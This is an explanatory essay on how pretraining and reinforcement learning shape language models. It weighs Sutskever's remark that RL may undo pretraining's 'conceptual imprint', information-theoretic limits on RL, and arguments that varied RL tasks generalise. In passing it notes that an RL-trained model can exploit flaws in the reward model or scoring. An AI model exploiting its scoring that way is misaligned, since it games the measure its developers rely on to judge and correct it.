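# Does pretraining improve language models evenly, and does reinforcement learning undo it?

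## How language models are trained, and Sutskever's remark about it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and much broader stage, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Everything after that is called post-training. A growing share of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely.

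Pretraining uses nearly any text that developers can find, while reinforcement learning (RL) works only on tasks that someone has chosen and found a way to score. Researchers disagree about what follows from that difference. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested in November 2025 that RL as people now practise it may be "undoing the conceptual imprint of pre-training". He said this in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The remark is one sentence long and easy to misread, and readers need to know what each stage of training does to distinguish its possible meanings.

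### Pretraining and its loss

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Intuitions on language models* (Wei, 2024) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to". A good model should give "drink" and "study" a fair amount of probability, and "aardvark" and "zucchini" almost none.

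Training then penalises the model according to how little probability it gave to the token that really came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the sentence "I really like chocolate": show the model the first three words, look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 costs the model 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 costs it 3.0. The average of these penalties over all the tokens is the loss:

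$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. For each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the network's parameters (billions or trillions of numbers) in the direction that lowers $L$. Some authors report perplexity, which is $e^L$, or "log-perplexity", which is another name for $L$.

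Wei describes next-word prediction on large data as "massively multi-task learning". Depending on the sentence, predicting the next word can require grammar, geography or arithmetic, and nobody has to list these skills in advance. This is the main reason to expect more pretraining to improve a model at every skill. It isn't proof, because $L$ is an average, which can drop when a model gets much better at predicting code but barely better at predicting poetry.

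Developers also make more choices during pretraining than the word "everything" suggests, so it is untargeted only by comparison with later training. Lambert (2026) writes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that a typical training set has 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and that labs gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much data as they use. Raschka expects some future gains to come from routine decisions such as how much code to include.

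Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on the RL stage, so it measures pretraining alone. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Pretraining clearly still produces gains, but OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so the curve is evidence about predicting code and doesn't show whether other abilities kept pace.

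Pretraining loss also doesn't measure changes made after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale. Lorica credits RL with much of the gain.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then named the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, replied to the same words with a complete sentence about Bush and the dates of his two terms. Both models named Bush, but post-training had changed how the model responded.

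Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good example answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, but it applies only to the tokens of the example answer. SFT uses far less data than pretraining. OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples in 2022, by Lambert's count, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024.

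Training by imitation requires someone to write the right answer. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices between answers. For example, a person might compare two drafts explaining the moon landing to a six-year-old. One describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing, and the other describes people who built a special rocket and came home safely. The person picks the second. Developers use many such choices to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The gap between two answers' scores determines the probability that one beats the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. Developers then use RL to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores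 highly.

For some tasks, a program can score the model's output without human judgement. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run code against tests. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Tülu 3 team coined the name in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek popularized the method with its R1 model in 2025. RLVR has no reward model for the language model to exploit. Lambert lists generalization to other tasks as its main difficulty.

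### One step of reinforcement learning

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic reinforcement learning loop as sampling responses, scoring them, and adjusting the parameters to favour responses with higher scores. For example, one of the paper's test problems, from a 2025 mathematics competition, asks for the number of pairs of integers $(x, y)$, each between −100 and 100, for which $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The answer is 117.

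Say the model writes eight attempts, picking each token partly at random so that the attempts differ. A checker reads only the final number and gives 1 for 117 and 0 for anything else. If two attempts are right, the group's average score is 0.25, which puts each correct attempt 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. In proportion to those differences, the update makes every token in the two correct attempts somewhat more likely in its context and every token in the six wrong ones somewhat less likely. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides the differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, giving about +1.73 and −0.58 here. Then the model gets another problem.

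The signal is crude because it scores only the final answer. The equation factors into two straight lines, one with 51 suitable points and the other with 67, and the lines share the point (0, 0). An attempt that gets all of this right but counts the shared point twice ends at 118 instead of 117. It scores zero, just as gibberish would, and training makes its correct steps less likely along with its one mistake. Sutskever made the same complaint to Patel about long tasks, where the model may take thousands of actions but learns nothing until it proposes a solution, and training then applies a single score to every action.

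A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because no attempt scores above the average. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries, about 96% of its groups of eight will contain no success. A model that never succeeds does not improve. Clay and colleagues saw this in a deliberately simple experiment that rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation, with no partial credit. Models that gave the quotation almost no probability at the start failed to learn it.

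Developers also commonly add a brake, so that the pursuit of reward does not wreck the model's fluency or lead it to exploit flaws in the scoring. Write $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen reference copy, usually the model as SFT left it. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

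The first term is the average reward. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers is from the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the reference model gave a right answer 25% of the time and a wrong one 75%, and training changed that to 90% and 10%, the divergence would be about 0.95. It grows steeply when the trained model often gives answers that the reference model hardly ever gave. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalised, and at $\beta = 0$ there is no penalty.

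The penalty matters to whether RL "undoes" pretraining because it is meant to keep the model from moving far from the earlier model. Clay and colleagues even describe post-training under the penalty as redistributing probability within the distribution that pretraining left. But the penalty covers only the model's outputs on the training prompts. It doesn't guarantee anything about the network's internal workings, or about what the model does with a poem if all those prompts were mathematics.

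### What Sutskever said

The interview came out on 25 November 2025, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Sutskever made the remark about 47 minutes in. He and Patel had been discussing whether a company should release powerful AI gradually, and he turned to continual learning, meaning learning that continues after release. He introduced the point as "another example of how language affects thinking". His earlier example was the word "scaling", which he said gave companies a low-risk way to invest and so determined what everyone worked on.

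Sutskever said that two terms, "AGI" and "pre-training", had shaped everyone's thinking. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", the label for programs that could beat Kasparov at chess but do nothing else. Pretraining then seemed to produce general AI, because more of it made a model better at everything, "more or less uniformly". He made the remark about RL undoing the imprint just before this description, and just after it he said that both ideas had "overshot the target". By that standard a human being is not an AGI either, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn as they go. The superintelligence he described is more like a brilliant 15-year-old who goes off to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

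The imprint could be on people or on the model. In the first reading, researchers learned from pretraining to expect each new model to be better at everything, and RL, which developers aim at one skill after another, is weakening that expectation. In the second, pretraining built concepts inside the network, and RL is damaging them.

The context favours reading the imprint as one on people's thinking. Sutskever said he was making a point about how words affect thinking, had just made a similar point about another word, and drew a conclusion about what AI developers should aim for. On this reading the remark may not be a complaint, since he thinks the old expectation went too far. The other reading, that the imprint is on models, also has some support. It is more natural to speak of a training method acting on a model than on opinions, and near the start of the interview Sutskever wondered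 whether RL makes models "a little too single-minded". But he called that the more whimsical of two explanations and did not connect it with the imprint. He never says in the interview that RL destroys concepts formed in pretraining. Others can draw that hypothesis from his phrase, and it is worth testing for its own sake.

The two claims need different evidence. For the claim about people, what researchers and companies wrote, forecast and paid for before and after RL became prominent can show whether they once expected a single general improvement with each generation and now plan skill by skill. That claim rests on the factual premise that gains from pretraining were even and gains from RL are not, which can be checked against test scores.

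Testing the claim about the model requires comparing the same model before and after RL. The claim would be supported if the model got worse at tasks that the RL left out, or lost internal features that the base model relied on. A lack of improvement on other tasks would not count. If RL on mathematics raises a model's mathematics score and leaves its legal reasoning unchanged, the RL had a narrow effect but did not undo anything. Even a drop is ambiguous, because a model can stop using a concept without losing it. If a different prompt or a little further training quickly restores the ability, the model never lost the concept. A fair test would also compare RL with a similar amount of SFT, since any further training might do the same harm.

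Neither claim implies that progress is about to stop. Three days after the interview, Sutskever added on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). The Decoder's original article presented the interview mainly as a call for fundamental research instead of ever-larger models. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever Joins the Skeptics* focused on RL and counted Sutskever among a growing number of researchers who doubt that RL can bring AI to the level of human experts.

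### Three views of reinforcement learning

Sutskever thinks RL as now practised is narrow because it improves the skills that developers pick, often with the test results they will publish in mind, and the improvement does not spread far enough. In the same conversation, Patel raised the alternative that if training on coding competitions does not give a model good judgement about software, developers could widen the set of tasks until it covers judgement too. A stronger version of this view is that enough variety in the tasks makes RL general, much as variety of text did for pretraining.

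The remaining view is that RL mostly draws on what pretraining supplied. Lambert calls this the "Elicitation Theory" of post-training, and Pachocki similarly writes that most other methods harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this view, RL could be narrow and still produce large gains, because a base model may have many abilities that it seldom shows. Lambert considers the matter open, because the theory developed around small amounts of post-training and labs now run RL for far longer. The full RL run for Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 processors, and the model's scores were still rising when the team had to stop. Lambert's core question is whether runs of that size only elicit more from the base model or teach it new abilities.

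## The case that pretraining helps everywhere and reinforcement learning only where it is aimed

Anyone who thinks RL is narrow has to explain why it would improve mathematics and code so much but do little elsewhere. One explanation is that developers have to choose what to train on, and they choose narrowly. Another is that RL gives a model too little information to improve it broadly. Some go further and argue that RL supplies too few training signals to shape a model nearly as much as pretraining does. That argument counts against the fear that RL undoes what pretraining built.

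### Developers choose the tasks

Sutskever told Patel that when companies relied on pretraining, they did not have to decide what data to use, because they used everything. For RL, developers have to decide what to train the model on. They build environments, which are settings where a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, and fill them with tasks that a grader can score. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams producing new environments. He said that because companies also want good test results on release day, people "take inspiration from the evals" when choosing these tasks, probably without meaning to.

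Sutskever was trying to explain why models do so well on hard tests but make baffling mistakes in use. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suggested that developers train models towards the tests. This explains the mistakes only if models also generalise poorly, which he thinks they do, so that practice on test-like tasks does little for other tasks. He also suggested that RL makes models too single-minded. Better choices by developers should help if the first explanation is right, but might not if RL itself narrows a model's attention. His only evidence for single-mindedness was the mistakes themselves, which both explanations fit.

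Sutskever illustrated the effect of narrow practice with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves all the problems, memorises the proof techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student but more so, because developers collect every past competition problem and then generate variations.

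The comparison helps with interpreting test scores, since a high score after 10,000 hours of practice is weaker evidence of general ability than the same score after 100. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the practice, because the students differ in talent as well as in hours. Sutskever attributed the second student's success to having "it". To measure the effect of practice alone, we would need to know whether another 9,900 hours of competition problems would make the same student worse at the rest of programming. Apart from the time lost, there is no obvious reason why they would. The comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that RL damages abilities a model already had.

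Patel also asked whether pretraining might itself be like the 10,000 hours of practice, except that nobody has to arrange the practice because nearly everything is somewhere in the text. Pretraining would then generalise no better than RL and would only cover more. Sutskever didn't really dispute this, and replied that pretraining's main strengths are that there is so much data and that nobody has to think hard about what to include.

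People in the industry confirm much of his account. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and the startups that sell them environments, for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Some coding tasks resemble SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark in which a model fixes a bug so that the project's own tests pass. The company Prime Intellect offers bounties for new environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, so somebody must decide a skill is worth paying for before RL can cover it. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but that training on them transfers less well to other abilities.

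The same interviews show that labs increasingly want training tasks that go beyond the tests and cover office work, such as filing expense reports, building pivot tables and updating customer records. A founder explained that labs focus most on what is valuable and what they can quantify. Labs are still choosing specific tasks that a program can grade, but they now choose them partly for what customers would pay for. That weakens Sutskever's complaint about tests, but his more basic point that someone has to choose what to train on still holds.

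The gap he wanted to explain was still there a year later. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards Epoch expects of people. The two best models averaged 65%. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

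Hong and colleagues give other reasons for such gaps besides training to the benchmark. Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, and their designers often calibrate them against older models instead of people. Either could make a model look better on tests than at work even if its RL had generalised well.

Developers aim pretraining at benchmarks too, because they adjust their filters for web text based on benchmark scores. Researchers at Apple did this openly in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They measured how similar 10 million web documents were to example questions from the training portions of benchmarks. Then they trained a simple classifier to predict that similarity for the entire collection, and by default kept the top-ranked 10% of the text. They compared filters by training more than 500 models, all far smaller than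 commercial ones.

When researchers aimed the filter at ten standard benchmarks, it matched a strong existing filter on them with a little under half the computation, but the models' broader abilities were somewhat weaker. When they aimed it at 39 different benchmarks instead, the models remained competitive on the original ten, which the filter had never used. The experiment involved no RL, yet pretraining still produced narrower models when the filter targeted the ten benchmarks than when it targeted the 39.

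So the argument from choice is sound, but it gives no reason to expect narrow results from RL that developers aim at enough different things. There is still a large practical difference, because variety comes almost free with web text but costs hundreds of dollars a task in RL. The Apple researchers also found that larger models did best with lighter filtering. The best share of text to keep rose from 3% to 30% as the computation grew a thousandfold, so the best choice of data moves towards Sutskever's "everything" as pretraining grows.

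### How much information a score carries

The philosopher Toby Ord has an explanation that doesn't depend on developers' motives. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the most a model could learn from each token of pretraining with the most it could learn from each token of RL.

Information is measured in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Seeing an event that you had given probability $p$ provides $-\log_2 p$ bits. The penalty in pretraining is the same quantity in different units. If a model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.5 and the word turns up, the penalty is 0.69, which is equivalent to one bit.

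An untrained model chooses the next token from 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities, so learning which one came next provides about 16 bits of information. Once the model has learned how common each token is, that falls to about 11 bits. Later in training, it can predict most tokens fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. As a check, Ord divides GPT-4's roughly 30 trillion bits of parameters by its roughly 10 trillion training tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

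In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the score carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at a success rate of 50%. At a success rate of 1%, a success is worth 6.6 bits but comes only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure is worth about 0.014 bits because the model was almost bound to fail. The average is 0.08 bits.

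That small amount is spread over a long attempt. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a well-known mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. The calculation below assumes 10,000 tokens per attempt and 3 bits per pretraining token.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per token | Ratio of pretraining to RL, per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
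| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 0.000047 | 64,000 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 370,000 |

If a model working as an agent uses a million tokens on one task, the ratio is 3 million even at the ideal success rate.

The idea that RL supplies very few bits has some experimental support. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reasons that if RL teaches so little, a small add-on to the model should be able to hold all of it. A run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. The researchers froze an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained only an add-on of about 3 million parameters. This achieved the same accuracy as training the whole model. At one bit per attempt, the 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from provided at most about two-thirds of a megabyte.

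Ord then has to explain why RL works so well, and suggests that it can take a system far past human ability at one task but lacks breadth. DeepMind used RL to build superhuman players of Go and of Atari video games, but its Go player couldn't play tic-tac-toe, and training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had targeted, from Ming dynasty politics to Harry Potter fan fiction, and the public kept finding abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that the developers hadn't known about. Ord hypothesizes that there will be far fewer such surprises as RL takes over from pretraining.

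The game-playing examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because those systems started with no knowledge and RL had to teach them everything. A language model can already read instructions and connect one subject with another when RL begins. Ord also qualifies the information argument by noting that the figures are ceilings, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the ceiling for RL, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Some bits are also more useful than others, and the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of little use.

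### Why few bits need not mean narrow learning

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Millidge, 2026) starts from that last concession. Millidge initially agreed with reasoning like Ord's and so found the success of RL mysterious. RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten, while ten steps of pretraining achieve essentially nothing.

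Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) poses another problem for the bit count. Developers can train a model to imitate its own successful attempts, with a loss at every token. This should easily beat RL according to the bit count, but Millidge reports that it does worse.

Millidge answers that most of the bits in pretraining are unrelated to the task. For example, if a correct solution uses "therefore" where "so" would work equally well, part of the signal in both pretraining and SFT is about that word choice, though it doesn't affect the answer. A pass-or-fail score provides only one bit, but that bit records whether the model succeeded at the task.

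Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained a handful of numbers that adjust it along fixed directions. With 13 such numbers, which occupy 26 bytes, RL raised the model's accuracy on primary-school word problems from 76% to 91%, while SFT raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. The researchers' explanation is that RL keeps sampling new attempts, so features that go with success add up while irrelevant ones cancel out. In their account, SFT doesn't separate the features of an example answer that matter from those that don't, so the model has to store them all.

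The 26-byte result has several limitations. The experiment covers only mathematics, and Llama models responded much less than Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. The SFT answers did not come from the model itself, so the comparison changes more than the scoring. Morris and colleagues also suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Still, the result shows that a few bytes can have a large effect when they contain the right information, which a comparison of raw bits does not capture.

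It also leaves open whether RL is narrow. The scores from a thousand attempts at geometry problems can carry at most a thousand bits, and so can the scores from a thousand attempts at a thousand different jobs, from proofreading to tax returns. Low information makes RL slow and compute-intensive per token, but the tasks determine how widely the learning is spread. Millidge also argues that RL makes uneven progress because it rewards only some tasks, and has little effect, or a slightly harmful one, on the rest. According to Millidge, pretraining doesn't generalise far either, and only seems to because predicting ordinary text involves so many different tasks. This is close to Patel's point about free practice. Millidge calls the essay speculative, and it contains no new experiments.

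Ord's argument can still hold in a modified form, as a limit on how many separate skills RL can teach. The word-problem training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, for a total of 90,000 attempts. If every other skill needed as many, and practice at one never helped with another, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have been enough for about 59 skills. This is a rough illustration, since some skills need far less practice and labs now run RL for longer. Scarce information leads to narrowness only if learning doesn't transfer between tasks, as this estimate assumes, and counting bits can't establish that.

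### Counting the training signals

A similar calculation came up on the forum LessWrong, where one participant suggested thinking of leading models as RL systems that started out as text predictors, rather than as text predictors with some post-training. Another replied that pretraining scores a prediction at every token, while RL might give one score per 1,000 tokens. For RL to supply as many scores as pretraining, it would need 1,000 of every 1,001 training tokens, or 99.9% of the total. The second participant thought this calculation overstated the share RL would need, but still expected pretraining to matter more than a comparison of computing budgets would suggest.

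The difference is larger when measured in bits. If a developer divided training tokens equally between pretraining and RL, and RL attempts were 10,000 tokens long and half of them succeeded, RL would provide about 0.003% of the information. Generating an attempt also takes more compute per token than processing existing text, so RL's share would be even smaller if the developer divided compute equally instead.

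By these numbers, RL teaches a model a few million bits, which is not enough to replace the contents of a network that holds trillions. Most of what the model knows after RL should therefore be what it knew before. This makes the claim that RL teaches too little to broaden a model hard to reconcile with the claim that it is wiping out what pretraining taught.

That expectation is reasonable about knowledge, but it doesn't rule out harm. One score in RL adjusts the probability of every token in the attempt, so the number of scores does not determine how far the parameters move. Millidge also notes that in a large model, a small change in the parameters can cause a large change in behaviour. A habit such as answering as briefly as possible takes very few bits to learn, and it would affect legal advice and poetry as well as the mathematics problems used in training, even if the model had lost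 no knowledge.

The information count limits only how much RL can teach a model, so RL could also destroy one outright. Enough random noise in the parameters would ruin a model without carrying any information.

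## The case that reinforcement learning becomes general when its tasks are varied

If RL is narrow because its tasks are narrow, developers could fix that by giving it more kinds of task. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this case to Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in an interview titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei thinks it is a "red herring" to say that RL differs from pretraining in this respect. He argues that pretraining also generalized poorly until developers widened the range of text.

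### Amodei's argument and Patel's objections

Amodei said he still believes "The Big Blob of Compute", a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017. It holds that clever methods matter much less than a few basic ingredients, including computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working as training is scaled up. Predicting the next token and pursuing a reward are both such objectives, so he expects RL to develop much as pretraining did.

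Amodei's main example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. As he remembers it, GPT-1 learned from fan fiction, and getting better at predicting fan fiction didn't help much with other text. Models began to generalize when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages from all over the web. He recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. It was doing a rough linear regression, which nobody had trained it to do.

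He thinks RL is partway through the same change. Developers started with competition mathematics, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He said that scores on a wide variety of RL tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds about the same number of points. He also said that training on tasks a program can check already makes models substantially better at tasks no program can check. He gave no figures for either claim.

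Patel thought that developers' behaviour was evidence against this. If models learned and generalized as people do, companies wouldn't need to build separate environments to teach them Excel, PowerPoint and Slack. Amodei agreed that models need far more examples than people, but pointed out that this is equally true of pretraining, which uses trillions of words. He suggested that both stages of training fall between human evolution and human learning, since a network starts from random numbers and a brain does not. In his view, learning on the job is closer to what a model does when it adapts to a long prompt.

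Patel then asked why anyone would bother with the environments if models can already adapt that way. Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, said the goal is to collect a lot of varied data that the model can generalize from, not to cover each skill.

This answer is coherent, but we can't confirm it from what labs buy, because a lab that wanted its model to use Slack and a lab that wanted its model to be good at office work in general would both buy a replica of Slack. The second lab would also have a reason to keep some programs out of training and test whether the model could use them anyway.

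Amodei said he was very confident about coding but slightly less so about planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. Patel also asked why he puts so much weight on whether a task is checkable, since people get good at both kinds. Amodei replied that he is "almost sure" about the uncheckable tasks too, because he already sees skills transfer to them from checkable ones. If he is wrong, many skills will carry over but some won't. He sees a 90% chance that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and uncheckable tasks account for roughly half of his remaining doubt.

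### What changed between GPT-1 and GPT-2

The history is a little more complicated than Amodei's summary. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained GPT-1 on more than 7,000 unpublished books, in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance. The model set new records on 9 of 12 language tasks, so what it learned from novels was useful well beyond novels, but the researchers had to fine-tune it separately on each task. GPT-2 could attempt tasks such as translation and summarization without fine-tuning, though often not very well.

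Building an RL environment for each office program looks a lot like fine-tuning GPT-1 for each task. On Amodei's view, developers should eventually be able to stop building a separate environment for each program.

It is harder to say how much of GPT-2's improvement came from breadth, because the size of the model, the amount of text and the variety of text all changed together. OpenAI described GPT-2 as having more than ten times GPT-1's parameters and more than ten times its data. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues, helps somewhat because it also reports results for a model of GPT-1's size trained on the new web text. The researchers tested their models on ten measures of language modelling without training on any of the test collections. The small model beat the previous records on four, and the full GPT-2, 13 times larger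 but trained on the same text, beat them on nine.

Broad text was already useful in a small model, but much of the gain came only with size. Even the small model was trained on more text than GPT-1, and the comparison was with other groups' records, not with GPT-1. The episode is consistent with Amodei's lesson about variety, but doesn't isolate the effect of variety. If variety helps only in a large enough model, RL experiments on small models could also understate its benefits.

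### What could serve as web text for RL

Radford, Wu and colleagues suspected that training on single tasks in single domains was a major reason why AI systems generalized badly. The obvious remedy was to train on many tasks, but the two most ambitious projects had managed only 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective. The researchers thought a model might need hundreds or thousands, which would be very difficult to keep making by hand. They wanted web text because it already contains practice at such tasks. For example, their paper lists passages where an English writer quotes a French phrase and then translates it.

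Amodei and Sutskever both co-wrote that paper, and each could cite it today. It supports Amodei on the value of variety but warns against relying on tasks that people have to construct. AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (not the podcaster) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that nobody has yet created an equivalent of the internet for RL, so developers still build most tasks from scratch.

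Money can partly close the gap. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At the task prices they report, that would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. GPT-2's training text came from about 8 million web pages, only 1.6 to 16 times as many. But training on 5 million tasks would cost another $12 billion, at one company's estimate of $2,400 of computing per task. The number of tasks also overstates their variety, because one replica of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of similar tasks.

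Code is the best candidate for a source of tasks comparable to web text, because programmers leave behind both problems and the means to check solutions. Kourabi and Dylan Patel describe an automated pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects. It kept changes that met several conditions, including that the project's tests failed before the change and passed after it. This left 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than 5% of the original pool, but nobody had to invent them. Another method creates tasks by having a language model insert bugs into working software.

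Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* proposes having models recreate existing software, which would supply a huge number of tasks. Mechanize, which sells RL environments, thinks RL needs tens of thousands of years' worth of task experience to generalize meaningfully. Even if the proposal works, its tasks all involve software. Novels and legal advice don't come with tests, so Amodei's case depends heavily on his claim about transfer to work that can't be checked.

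At least one developer says it has already followed this strategy. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, a release announcement from February 2026, attributes most of the model's post-training gains over its predecessors to scaling up "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". The company says it aimed for difficult, generalizable environments rather than particular test results. Its evidence is an improving average rank on five benchmarks, all of which test models as agents. These benchmarks are too narrow to show general improvement, and some of the training tasks may have resembled them. By writing "we could conceive", the company also concedes Sutskever's point that people still have to think of the tasks.

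### What RL scaling curves show

Amodei's other argument is that RL now scales as pretraining did. The most detailed public evidence comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to compare ways of doing RL. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and found that its progress followed an S-shaped curve:

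$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the share of attempts that succeed after computing $C$, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ sets the curve's steepness. With $B = 2$, close to the value the researchers found for ScaleRL in one comparison, a model makes half the possible gain by $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% by twice that amount and 94% by four times.

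The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the model's performance stayed close to the prediction until they stopped the run at 100,000. The ceiling depended on the training setup. Calculating the network's final layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one experiment, and letting the model write longer answers also raised it. A larger model surpassed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL computation.

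An S-curve is compatible with Amodei's steady gains, because its middle looks like a straight line when computing power is plotted on a logarithmic scale. At $B = 2$, the curve rises from a quarter to three-quarters of the possible gain as computing power triples. A developer who saw only that stretch could easily miss the ceiling.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both shapes to 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and often could hardly tell them apart. When they continued to 350 steps, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and some code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also shows straight-line gains on training tasks, and smooth gains on tasks left out of training. Meta doesn't say how different the left-out tasks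 were from the training tasks.

These studies support Amodei's claim that RL responds predictably to more computing, at least until it approaches a ceiling, but they offer much less support for his claim about generalization. Khatri and colleagues measured progress on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the collection they trained on. They used additional computing to make more passes through that collection, which is like training GPT-1 for longer on its novels.

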